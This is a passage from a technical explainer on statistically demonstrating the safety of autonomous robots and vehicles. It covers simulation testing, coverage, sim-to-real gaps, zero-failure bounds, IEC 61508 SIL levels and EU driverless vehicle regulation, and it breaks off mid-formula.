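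Searches are still among the best ways to improve a robot before release. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes a search for testing ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot made by ANYbotics. The search recreates real operation in simulation from recorded data, then changes the scenario step by step to make it harder for the robot. During a six-month trial, it found faults in the robot's algorithms that manual testing had missed. ANYbotics now requires new software to go through these tests before release and also uses them to compare versions.

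### Four planned tests and 100 random ones

A run in which a rule never applies will pass without testing that rule, so developers sometimes want to make sure that the rule applies. Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots*, compared three ways to do this. In their simulation, a robot with a humanoid upper body hands an object to a person, much as in Webster's tests.

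For 100 tests, they put the person's actions together at random, so the simulated person often ignored the handover procedure. For another 100, they made sure that the person at least activated the robot. For the last four, they built a model of the robot and the person and used a model checker to find sequences of events in which particular rules applied. They turned the person's part of each sequence into a test. The results for four of the rules were:

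| Rule | Random: applied | Random: broken | Robot activated: applied | Robot activated: broken | Model-based: applied | Model-based: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the object if the sensors report that the person is ready | 0 of 100 | – | 0 of 100 | – | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Don't release it otherwise | 30 of 100 | 0 | 94 of 100 | 0 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Don't close the hand when the person is too close | 46 of 100 | 2 | 100 of 100 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
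| Keep the hand below 0.25 m/s in any collision with the person | 0 of 100 | – | 0 of 100 | – | 1 of 4 | 1 |

The four model-based tests triggered every monitor, but neither set of 100 did. Random actions rarely lead to a successful handover, because the person has to send two voice commands at the right times and then show the robot that they are ready. The model checker searches the model systematically and returns a sequence in which the rule applies.

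However, the team had aimed all four tests at other rules, not at causing a collision, and in one of them the robot happened to hit the person at more than 0.25 m/s. With only one collision in four tests, it's hard to say how reliably the method would trigger that monitor. In two of the random tests, the robot closed its hand when the person was too close, which the other tests missed. Araiza-Illan and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test, because random tests can create situations that the engineers haven't thought of.

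None of these results measures how often the robot would fail in real use. The random tests made every possible human action equally likely, but real people mostly try to take the object.

### Why full coverage doesn't measure residual risk

Triggering every monitor is one form of coverage. Developers can also list the scenarios in which a robot will work and count how many they have tested. Even full coverage doesn't measure residual risk, the failure probability that may remain after all tests have passed.

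Suppose the warehouse developers divide the aisle into five sections, walking speeds into four ranges and light levels into three. This makes 60 scenarios, and the robot passes one test in each, so coverage is 100%. If they then split each section and range in two, there are 480 scenarios, and the same 60 tests cover only 12.5% of them, even though the robot and the evidence haven't changed.

Running each scenario only once also gives little evidence about how safely the robot handles it. If a scenario makes up 5% of trips and the robot fails in 1 in 100 of those, it will pass a single test 99% of the time. Yet failures in this scenario alone would occur once in 2,000 trips, or about every ten days.

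Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, compared coverage with failures for simulated robot arms. They had eight ways of causing trouble, such as delaying the robot's commands or swapping two objects in its instructions. Combined with six tasks and two control programs, these made 74 valid combinations. In each of five rounds of testing, their method aimed tests at all 74 and got usable results for 63. They compared it with a random choice of valid tests and with a simple rule that always chose the first suitable kind of trouble, giving each method 600 tests over the five rounds:

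| Method | Combinations targeted per round | Usable tests that broke a safety rule | Distinct patterns of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 74 of 74 | 35% | 27 |
| Random | 59 to 63 of 74 | 36% | 39 |
| First suitable kind | 12 of 74 | 41% | 8 |

The method with full coverage found fewer distinct patterns of failure than random choice, and the method with the least coverage had the highest share of unsafe runs. Tian and colleagues conclude that coverage and variety are different goals. Coverage is still useful for finding combinations that nobody has tested, though these can be harmless, and a combination that has been tested can still have a serious fault that the test missed.

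To estimate p from the scenario results, the developers have to weight each scenario's failure rate by its share of real trips, as in the calculation that first gave 1 in 19,000. Within each scenario, they also have to choose runs in the proportions that occur in real use, or weight the results to match. If a scenario covers walking speeds from 0.5 to 2 m/s but all its tests use 2 m/s, the measured failure rate is misleading.

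### When scenarios beat random testing

Testing by scenario may still be the best way to find faults. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compare it with random testing for self-driving cars and show that either can win. Their paper also discusses simulator fidelity, but this comparison doesn't depend on it. They assume that the car has one fault, which makes it fail with probability q on a random run, and that a single failure lets the developers remove the fault completely. After t random tests, the expected failure probability is

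q × (1 − q)^t

because the fault remains only if all t tests pass.

In one of the two cases, the fault is equally likely to show up in every scenario. Scenario tests are better than random tests if each is more likely to reveal the fault, and worse if each is less likely. Suppose the warehouse robot fails to recognise people in a certain reflective jacket, which causes a failure in 1 run in 1,000. Developers will probably find the fault sooner than random testing would if they put the jacket on every tenth simulated person, but they will never find it if they vary the person's speed and position and always use the same ordinary clothes.

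In the other case, the fault shows up in only one scenario, and the developers divide their tests equally among all of them. Suppose there are 20 scenarios and 1,000 tests, so each scenario gets 50. The robot fails in 1 in 50 runs in which someone steps out from behind a shelf and never fails otherwise. The better method then depends on how common that scenario is in the warehouse:

| Share of trips in which someone steps out | Chance that random tests find the fault | Chance that scenario tests find it | Expected p after random tests | Expected p after scenario tests |
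|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 64% | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 13,700 |
| 30% | 99.8% | 64% | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 460 |

When people step out in only 1% of trips, about 10 of the 1,000 random tests include someone stepping out, so the set with 50 scenario tests does better. When people step out in 30% of trips, about 300 random tests include it, and random testing does better because the other method uses 950 runs on situations in which the robot never fails. The two methods are about equal when people step out in 5% of trips, since 50 of 1,000 tests is also 5%.

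Random testing also tends to find the faults that cause the most failures. Zhao and colleagues cite Edward Adams's study of large IBM programs, which found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs" that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal use. A team could fix hundreds of these and hardly change p, whereas fixing one common fault could make the system much safer.

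Developers can use scenarios and searches to find faults, then use random runs from the operating mix to measure the faults that remain. Zhao and colleagues recommend roughly this division, although they note that each type of testing can sometimes serve both purposes.

### Estimating the chance of new behaviour

Developers may also want to know whether more testing would show them anything new. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a simple way to estimate this, which biologists use to judge how many species they haven't yet seen. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about

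(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

Suppose the developers sort 10,000 runs by what the robot did, such as "braked for one person" or "waited for two people to pass", and find that 20 behaviours occurred only once. The chance that the next run will show a new behaviour is then about 20/10,000, or 0.2%.

Of the 10,000 runs, 20 showed a behaviour that appeared in no other run, so each of those 20 would have shown something new if it had come last. If the order of the runs doesn't matter, the next run has about the same chance of showing something new as the last one did, which is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. With only 20 such behaviours the estimate is rough, and the true chance could easily be 0.1% or 0.3%.

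The developers could stop testing when this estimate falls below 0.1%, for example. The runs have to be independent and come from the operating mix, so targeted tests don't count. The estimate also depends on how finely the developers sort the behaviours, just as coverage depends on how they divide the scenarios. If they recorded the robot's speed to the nearest millimetre per second, almost every run would show a new behaviour, whereas recording only whether it braked would soon turn up nothing new.

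The robot can do something new without failing, such as waiting for three people to pass for the first time. It can also fail during its most familiar behaviour, by braking for a person a tenth of a second too late. The 0.2% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on p.

The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether further random testing is likely to teach the developers much about what the robot does than for limiting its failure rate. It would be an approximate upper limit on that rate if every run of a given behaviour had the same verdict and all the behaviours seen so far were safe, because any failure would then have to be a new behaviour. But all 10,000 runs would then have passed, and the zero-failure formula would give a much lower limit of 0.03% at 95% confidence.

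## How far simulated results carry over to a robot in use

Developers do most of their targeted testing in a simulator, so the failure rates they calculate are for a simulated robot. The real robot may fail more often because its brakes, its sensors or the people around it behave differently than in the simulator. A claim about the real robot's safety therefore requires both enough simulated runs and a limit on how much its failure rate could differ from the simulated one.

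### Three parts of the difference

Suppose developers estimate the failure probability twice, once from simulated runs and once from physical ones. In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues split the difference between the two estimates into three parts:

simulated estimate − real estimate
= (simulated estimate − true simulated p)
+ (true simulated p − true real p)
+ (true real p − real estimate)

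The first part is chance variation in the simulated sample, which shrinks as the developers do more simulated runs. The second is the simulator gap, which they can reduce only by improving the simulator, not by doing more runs. The third is chance variation in the physical sample, which shrinks only with more physical runs.

Suppose the warehouse developers know only that the real robot's failure probability is at most 0.001 higher than the simulated robot's. If every simulated run passes, they can put a limit of about 3/n on the simulated p, but they have to add 0.001 to get a limit for the real robot:

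| Clean simulated runs | Limit on simulated p | Limit on real p |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | just over 1 in 1,000 |

To claim that the real robot fails at most once in a million runs, testers would have to know the gap between the simulated and real failure rates about a thousand times more precisely. Measuring it that precisely with matched pairs of simulated and physical runs would take about 3 million physical runs, so using the simulator would not reduce the amount of physical testing.

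### An example with 500 road scenarios

Zhao and colleagues propose a way to check whether a simulator is accurate enough. Developers choose a tolerance, such as 0.02, and accept the simulator if they are at least 95% confident that the simulated and real estimates of risk differ by no more than that. Zhao's team call this risk estimation fidelity and illustrate it with made-up figures for a self-driving car, counting each near miss as a failure.

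The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios drawn from its operating mix, a rate of 0.034. In 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios it has 45, a rate of 0.0225. The difference is 0.0115, with a standard error of 0.0088. Treating the difference as normally distributed around 0.0115, Zhao's team calculate an 83% probability that it lies within the tolerance, so the simulator fails the check. They then try twice more:

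| Simulator | Near misses | Simulated rate | Difference from road rate | Probability of being within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 in 2,000 | 0.0225 | 0.0115 | 83% |
| Original, more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 0.0255 | 0.0085 | 91% |
| Improved | 58 in 2,000 | 0.0290 | 0.0050 | just over 95% |

Doubling the simulated runs only lowers the standard error from 0.0088 to 0.0085, because most of that error comes from the 500 road scenarios. The probability rises mainly because the new simulated rate happens to be closer to the road rate.

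The improved simulator passes, so the developers run it 50,000 times and see 1,415 near misses. This gives a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.030 for the simulated rate. They widen it by the tolerance of 0.02 on each side to allow for the gap between the simulated and real rates, and get 0.007 to 0.050 for the real rate. The confidence in this wider interval drops to 90% because each of the two steps has a 5% chance of being wrong.

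However, the 500 road scenarios alone give a 90% interval of about 0.021 to 0.047. That interval lies entirely inside the other one, so the simulation has added nothing to what the developers know about the real rate. Zhao and colleagues say that their interval may be tighter on one side than the one from road data alone. In this example it is only very slightly tighter, and only compared with the 95% road interval, which also ends at about 0.050 but has higher confidence.

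More simulation couldn't have changed this. Even if the two rates had matched exactly after an unlimited number of simulated runs, the road sample's standard error of 0.0081 would have kept the tolerance at 0.016 or more. The final interval would then have been at least 0.032 wide, compared with 0.027 for the road interval. The developers use 500 road scenarios to check the simulator and then use the simulator to estimate the road rate, so the uncertainty in those 500 scenarios remains in the final estimate.

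The simulator may still help the developers find faults, by studying simulated near misses, and try out a new version of the software before it goes on the road. But to put a limit on the new version's real failure rate, they would need a reason to think that the gap between simulated and real failure rates is no larger for that version than for the old one.

### From agreeing estimates to a limit on the gap

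The definition of risk estimation fidelity compares two estimates, but widening the interval by 0.02 is justified only if the two true rates are within 0.02 of each other. Estimates can agree by chance. For example, if the true rates differed by 0.021, two estimates with a combined standard error of 0.0089 would still come within 0.02 of each other about 45% of the time.

The calculation in the example is stricter than the definition. With that standard error, a simulator passes only if the observed difference is no more than about 0.005, and one with a true gap of 0.02 would pass only about 5% of the time. So with a single attempt, it is roughly sound to infer from a pass that the true gap is below 0.02. But the example involves three attempts against the same road results, which can raise the chance of a wrong acceptance above 5%.

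The calculation is unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose the warehouse robot passes 500 physical runs and 50,000 simulated ones. The estimated failure rates and their estimated standard errors are then all zero, so the formula gives a 100% probability that the estimates agree, however small the tolerance. But by the rule of three, the real robot could fail in up to 0.6% of its runs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out cases where failures are too rare for the normal approximation, but those cases matter most for a robot that works among people.

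They also point out that the two kinds of error aren't equally serious. A simulated failure that never happens on the road wastes some engineering time, while a real hazard that the simulator misses can kill someone. An upper limit on the real p requires only that the real robot not be much worse than the simulated one, so a one-sided check would be enough. They suggest a Bayesian version of this check as future work.

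### A separate limit for each state and command

A simulator may model gentle braking well and hard braking badly, so a single number describes its error only crudely. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, calculate a function that gives a separate limit on the error for each state of the robot and each command. For the warehouse robot, the limit might be 0.01 m/s per step at low speed and 0.05 m/s at high speed with a heavy bin. A controller can then leave a wider margin where the error may be larger.

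The function γ compares a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator that includes random effects such as sensor noise. For every state x and command u, it has to satisfy

|average next state in the simulator − next state in the model| ≤ γ(x, u)

To find such a function, Sangeerth's team do the following:

1. They choose sample states so that every possible state is close to one of them.
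2. For each sample state and command, they run the simulator for one step many times, average the results, and compare the average with the model's prediction.
3. They fit a function that is at least as large as every difference they found, with an allowance for the error in the averages.
4. They add a further allowance for the states between the samples.

The third step assumes a known limit on how much the simulator's results vary. The fourth assumes a Lipschitz condition, like the one for safety margins that change slowly. Sangeerth and colleagues say the Lipschitz condition isn't restrictive because engineers can estimate the limit on the rate of change from data, but the estimate would miss a steep change between two samples. Their proof also limits the chance of error for only one state and command at a time. A guarantee for all combinations of state and command at once would seem to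 need a correction for how many there are.

Sangeerth and colleagues show why the random effects matter. They tested a controller for a small wheeled robot, designed with an earlier method that assumes the simulator behaves the same way every time. In 1,000 runs from one starting point in a simulator with noise, the robot hit an obstacle in 44.

Despite the title, the method measures the gap between a model and a simulator, not between simulation and reality. It assumes that the simulator is close to reality. In principle, developers could replace the simulator with physical measurements, but they would have to set up the real robot in every sample state and repeat every command many times.

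### Controllers that passed in simulation and went on to hardware

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, use a statistical test to decide when a controller is ready to leave the simulator. A controller passes if the test shows with 99% confidence that it breaks a safety limit or falls short of its promised performance in at most 1% of simulated runs. That takes 459 runs without a failure, according to the zero-failure formula. The runs start at random points in a defined region of positions, speeds and angles. After each pass, the program enlarges the region, retrains the controller and tests it again.

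The team did this for a cart that balances a pole and for a small four-rotor drone. The final controllers completed their tasks on the physical machines, even with a powerful fan blowing at them. For comparison, the team also built controllers mathematically proven safe for a simplified model. The one for the drone failed the physical test with the fan, where the simplified model no longer described the drone well enough.

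Controllers that passed the statistical test also sometimes failed later. The team tried controllers from the first stage of training, which had passed the same 1% test for a smaller starting region. One of the two cart controllers failed to balance the pole. Neither drone controller finished its course in a second, more detailed simulator, and one crashed. Either the course took the drone outside the region in which it had passed, or the second simulator behaved differently from the first. The 1% limit covers neither case, because it applies only to runs from one region in one simulator.

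The physical results are encouraging, but they can't confirm that the cart's failure rate is within the 1% limit. The team tested the cart from three starting distances, with and without the fan. Confirming the limit at 95% confidence would take 299 physical runs without a failure. Curcio and colleagues leave a tighter link between their statistical test and real-world guarantees to future work.

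### How well simulated runs predict physical ones

A more direct check is to repeat each physical run in simulation under matching conditions and compare the results. The usual measure is the correlation, which is 1 if the two results rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if the simulated result doesn't help to predict the physical one. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, made such comparisons for a self-driving car and a four-legged robot. Badithela and colleagues made them for a robot arm that picks up objects, most of them toy kitchen items:

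| Robot and measure | Matched pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, closest distance to another vehicle | 138 | 0.995 |
| Arm trained on one task, score with varied objects | 60 | 0.72 |
| Arm trained on several tasks, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 |
| The same arm, three of the four positions | 60 | −0.05 |
| Four-legged robot, error in following speed commands | 200 | 0.07 |

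The car's simulator rebuilt scenes from recorded drives with the same driving software, so the recording probably already contained much of what determined the distance. The four-legged robot learned to walk in simulation, yet its simulated errors barely predicted its physical ones.

For the arm trained on several tasks, one of the four starting positions was harder than the others, both in simulation and in reality. Leaving it out removed the correlation between simulated and physical results. The simulation therefore reproduced the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but it couldn't be used to predict how the arm would do with a particular object in an easy position. Badithela's team had tried to match the runs by using the same random seed for both and averaging 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each physical one.

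*ROBOGATE* (2026), which searches for the conditions that make simulated robot arms fail, similarly warns that the boundaries it finds between success and failure hold for the simulator and must be checked on a real robot. Earlier research suggests that simulators are better at showing which conditions cause failures than the exact values at which failures begin.

Even when simulated and real measurements are highly correlated, a robot can pass a safety check in simulation and fail it in reality. Suppose the warehouse simulator always places the person 5 cm too far away. The simulated and real distances have a correlation of 1, but a robot moving at 0.4 m/s with a person 1.47 m away breaks its rule in reality and passes in simulation, where the distance is 1.52 m. In Webster's handover tests, the robot passed every simulated check of one rule but failed about a tenth of the physical ones.

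### What a few physical runs and many simulated ones can save

Badithela's method uses a few matched pairs to correct a large simulated sample, and how much this saves depends on the correlation. Luo and colleagues use a similar estimate,

average of (real result − β × simulated result) over the pairs
+ average of (β × simulated result) over the extra runs

where β sets how far the estimate relies on the simulator. With n pairs, k extra runs, a correlation of ρ and the best choice of β, the variance, which is the square of the standard error, is

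(variance of one real result / n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

As k grows, the last fraction approaches 1, so n pairs can never be worth more than n/(1 − ρ²) physical runs:

| Correlation | Most that 100 pairs can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 100 physical runs |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.72 | 208 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.995 | about 10,000 |

Adding 781 simulated runs to the car's 138 pairs gave an average distance as precise as 807 physical runs would have. For the four-legged robot, 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by only 0.3%. Luo's team then used 50 of its 200 pairs to train a small program that predicts the physical error from the simulated one and the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 pairs could now give the same precision as 200 physical tests, but the training had used another 50, so the net saving was about five tests. Training on data from other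 robots or earlier software would avoid using up those pairs. *X4Val* (2026) develops this idea for cases where matched pairs aren't available.

Extra simulation also has a limited benefit in Badithela's method. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulated runs, the confidence interval for the arm trained on one task narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. For the arm trained on several tasks, the first 500 extra runs gave most of the benefit, and going up to 50,000 showed where it levels off. In the case where simulated and real results were uncorrelated, simulation didn't help. The guarantee assumes that the physical and simulated objects come from the same distribution. In practice, the team had about 120 real objects and took the extra simulated ones from an existing collection, leaving out those with no real counterpart.

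These savings apply to averages, such as a mean score or distance, and are smaller for estimates of how often a rare failure happens. Suppose the real robot and the simulated one each fail once in 1,000 runs, and the simulator predicts half of the real failures. The correlation is then about 0.5, so 100 pairs give at most as much information as 133 physical runs. The developers couldn't measure that correlation from 138 pairs, because those pairs would probably include no failures. Luo and colleagues write that rare, severe outcomes and known types of failure need separate tests.

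### Using simulators only to place bets

All of these methods depend on the simulator in some way. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, present one whose guarantee holds however bad the simulator is. It treats each possible value m of the real average as a claim to bet against. Every claim starts with a wealth of 1, and after each physical run the developers multiply it by

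1 + λ × (result − m)

The wealth works like the evidence value in Snyder's comparisons of control programs. The developers set the stake λ before each run and reject any value of m whose wealth reaches 20. The remaining values form a 95% confidence interval, which is valid whenever the developers choose to stop.

Developers use simulators only to choose the stakes. Before each physical run, the method combines the predictions of many simulators, giving more weight to those that have predicted the physical results well so far. Good predictions make the wealth of wrong values grow faster, which narrows the interval. If the predictions are bad, the interval stays wide but is still valid. In Chen and Weng's experiments, which included real robot tests, the intervals were about 52% narrower than those of other methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer physical runs.

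Chen and Weng contrast this with methods that need stronger assumptions. Vincent and colleagues' bounds allow for a gap between simulation and reality, but developers must assume its size. The bounds may be wrong if the assumed gap is too small, and they become wide if it is too large. Methods based on matched pairs need conditions that a simulator can reproduce, and *X4Val* guarantees its result only as the sample becomes very large.

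If a robot never fails in testing, however, even perfect betting does not reduce the number of physical runs needed. Here a failure counts as 1, a pass counts as 0, and m is 1 in 1,000. The wealth must never go below zero, so a clean run can multiply it by at most 1/(1 − m), or about 1.001. At that rate, the wealth takes 2,995 clean runs to reach 20, the same number the zero-failure formula requires. No other method could do better without trusting the simulator, because a robot that fails once in 1,000 runs has more than a 5% chance of getting through any smaller number without a failure.

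### When the operating mix changes

Even a perfect simulator would give the wrong p if its runs came from the wrong operating mix. *ROBOGATE*, for example, varies an object's size and mass independently, although in reality larger objects tend to be heavier. The mix can also change after the tests. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks, and in a warehouse a new shelf layout or a busy season could change it.

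In the earlier example, moving the robot to a busier warehouse made p about four times higher, but the effect can be larger. Suppose the robot fails once in 1,000 runs in one scenario, such as someone stepping out from behind a shelf, and once in a million in all others. If that scenario is 1% of use, then

p = 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-5

If it becomes 10% of use, p rises to about 1.0 × 10^-4:

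| Share of the dangerous scenario | p | Average time between failures at 200 trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10^-6 | 7 years |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 15 months |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 7 weeks |
| 30% | 3.0 × 10^-4 | 17 days |

Developers rarely know the failure probability in each scenario, but they can still work out how much a change of mix could matter at worst. If the robot behaves the same way within each scenario as before, then

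new p ≤ old p × (largest ratio of new share to old share)

because no scenario's contribution can grow by more than that ratio. Suppose 2,995 clean runs from the old mix supported a limit of 1 in 1,000. When the dangerous scenario goes from 1% to 10% of use, the largest ratio is 10, so those runs support only a limit of 1 in 100. They included that scenario only about 30 times, which is too few to say much about it. If the new mix includes a situation that never occurred in the old one, the ratio is infinite and the old runs support no limit at all.

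The shares are estimates too. If the developers watched 200 trips and saw the dangerous scenario twice, its true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%, at 95% confidence. With the failure probabilities above, that range would put p between about 2 × 10^-6 and 4 × 10^-5.

A change in the mix of scenarios is much easier to notice than a change in the failure rate. When the dangerous scenario rises from 1% to 10% of use, the robot meets it about 20 times a day instead of twice, so a monitor that counts these encounters would show the change within a day or two. A developer who relied on failures instead would wait seven weeks on average for the first one.

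A change in the mix of conditions can also widen the gap between simulated and real failure rates. Suppose half of all trips are in bright light and half in dim light. The simulated robot fails in 2% of bright trips and 4% of dim ones, while the real robot fails in 4% of bright trips and 2% of dim ones. Both fail in 3% of trips overall, so the simulator appears accurate. But in a warehouse with skylights, where 90% of trips are in bright light, the simulated rate would be 2.2% and the real one 3.8%. Developers who want to use a simulator for more than one warehouse therefore need to compare it with the real robot in each scenario separately.

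## What standards, regulators and developers treat as enough

Suppose the warehouse developers have compared their simulator with the real robot, checked the operating mix, and can say with 95% confidence that the robot fails in at most 1 in 1,000 runs. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a failure does. At 200 trips a day, a robot that fails at exactly that rate breaks its rule every five days on average. If 1 in 100 of those violations injures someone, an injury will happen about every 500 days. A company might accept that rate for bruised ankles but not for broken ones.

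Whether the evidence is enough depends on decisions about how much risk to tolerate, how much confidence to require, and which evidence besides tests to count. A stricter risk limit or a higher confidence level requires more test runs without a failure. Other evidence, such as a proof that the code of a monitor that can intervene is correct, can reduce the number needed. Statistics can't settle these decisions, so standards and regulators make some of them and leave the rest to developers and assessors.

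### Safety levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general international standard for electronic systems that keep machines and plants safe, for example by opening a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats. It gives each safety function a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4, and each level comes with a limit on how often the function may fail. The limit is per demand for functions that act only when called on, and per hour for functions that work continuously. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculated how much failure-free operation would support each limit at 95% confidence:

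| Level | Limit per demand | Clean demands | Limit per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 10^-5 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 10^-6 | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10^-7 | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10^-8 | 300 million |

At 99% confidence, the 3s become 4.6s.

Suppose the warehouse robot has to stop whenever the fire alarm sounds, and this function has to meet SIL 3. The exact requirement is 2,995 clean demands. Real alarms might come once a year, so the developers have to trigger the alarm themselves. At one test a minute, they would finish in about 50 hours. But the tests have to cover the same variety of situations as real alarms would. If the robot is always idle when the alarm sounds, 2,995 passes show very little about whether it would stop while carrying a heavy bin through a doorway.

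The robot has to obey the speed rule whenever it is driving, so the hourly limit applies instead. Demonstrating SIL 3 would then take 30 million hours without a failure, or about three and a half years with 1,000 robots running day and night.

In practice, developers rarely do either calculation. Ladkin and Littlewood call it an "apparent oddity" that the standard applies a function's failure limit to the software that serves it, but doesn't require anyone to show that the software meets that limit. Instead, the standard recommends development methods for each level. The two researchers know of very few cases in which developers demonstrated the failure rate adequately to an assessor. So when a supplier describes software as SIL 3, this usually means that the developers used the methods recommended for SIL 3, not that the software has passed 3,000 demands in a row.

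### Why plugging in the numbers isn't enough

Annex D of IEC 61508's seventh part covers statistics for software that already has a record of use. It uses the zero-failure mathematics to calculate how much failure-free operation supports a given limit. It warns that only people "competent in statistical analysis" should use it, but Ladkin and Littlewood find that such people would learn less from it than from a basic course. Assessors have told Ladkin that a sizeable number of developers simply enter their hours of operation and conclude that their software meets SIL 2, 3 or 4.

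One of their examples is a client who wants to use an existing operating system for a SIL 3 function. The client has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function, more than three times the 30 million in the table. Ladkin and Littlewood would still reject the calculation unless the client could document that:

- the runs are independent, and each has the same chance of failure;
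- the record includes every failure and no false alarms;
- the software will receive the same distribution of inputs in its new use as it did in the old one.

The operating system does not easily meet the first condition. The natural unit is a run from start-up to shutdown, but the core of Linux is designed to leave part of its memory uncleared at start-up, because it uses the leftover contents to generate random numbers. One run can therefore affect the next.

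To show why the third condition matters, they describe software with a maintenance mode that is switched on by a particular combination of inputs. In this mode, the software doesn't perform its safety function. The supplier leaves maintenance sessions out of its records because they don't seem relevant to normal operation. If the client's machine occasionally produces that combination by accident, the software will fail, even though the old and new inputs differ in only one respect.

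They conclude that the two distributions must be identical, and go too far in adding that exactly the same input sequences must occur in the future as in the past. The zero-failure formula requires past and future runs to come from the same operating mix, but it doesn't require them to repeat each other. No two trips of the warehouse robot are exactly alike, yet a random sample of trips still supports a limit on the failure rate of the others. The distributions don't have to match exactly either if the developers can say how much more common any situation could become, because they can multiply the limit by that ratio. Neither point helps the client, because the old record contained no inputs that switch on maintenance mode, which makes the ratio infinite.

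Another of their examples shows how a condition can fail without anyone suspecting it. A developer had tried to make sure that a program didn't depend on GPS signals, and assured assessors that it didn't. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. If the old record came entirely from places with good reception, no number of hours without failure would have revealed this dependence.

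Ladkin and Littlewood also describe 95% confidence as a 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its limit. That reading requires a prior, such as the uniform one. Their main conclusion, which doesn't depend on this reading, is that statistics alone are rarely enough and that assessors usually also need to know how the software is built and what it is required to do.

### The robot standards

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, is its first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). The trade report *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* lists new classes of robot among the changes, each with its own functional-safety requirements and test methods. Functional safety concerns how reliably protective functions work, such as an emergency stop or a speed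 limit. For the warehouse robot, such requirements would apply to the equipment that enforces the 0.25 m/s limit. They don't set a number of clean runs for the robot as a whole.

ISO 13482 covers robots that work outside factories, such as delivery or care robots. Its current edition dates from 2014, and in June 2026 its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. The draft bases its safety requirements on the conditions in which robots and people touch, and adds material on functional safety.

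Both standards treat safety largely as a matter of protective functions. This suits a robot if a simple function can stop its dangerous behaviour. It suits a self-driving car less well, because a car can have an accident with every component working as designed, for example when its camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448 covers such hazards in road vehicles. Under it, developers choose a criterion for acceptable risk and derive testing targets from it, but the standard doesn't set one number for all vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

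### The European rules for driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines a risk target, compulsory tests and a review of the manufacturer's evidence. It covers fully automated vehicles on set routes or in set areas, as well as automated parking. The European Commission last amended it in March 2026. In the 2022 text, a risk is "unreasonable" if the overall risk to passengers and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

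A footnote suggests a limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation for bringing a vehicle to market, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it also leads to no unreasonable risk.

Under the zero-failure formula, a manufacturer needs about 30 million hours without a death to show at 95% confidence that its vehicles meet a limit of 10^-7 per hour. A trial fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night would need 34 years. The limit is meant for vehicles that aren't on the market yet, so no manufacturer could have such a record when applying for approval. The limit can guide design and risk analysis, but manufacturers have to rely mainly on evidence other than hours driven to show that they meet it.

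The compulsory tests are much more specific. An approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests on tracks and roads, and it chooses the combinations of speed, target and road layout. In one test, the vehicle must stay in its lane for at least five minutes, including when the vehicle in front swerves. At up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must also avoid any pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

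When another vehicle cuts in, the regulation requires the automated vehicle to avoid a collision only if it has enough time. The least time to collision, in seconds, works out as

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

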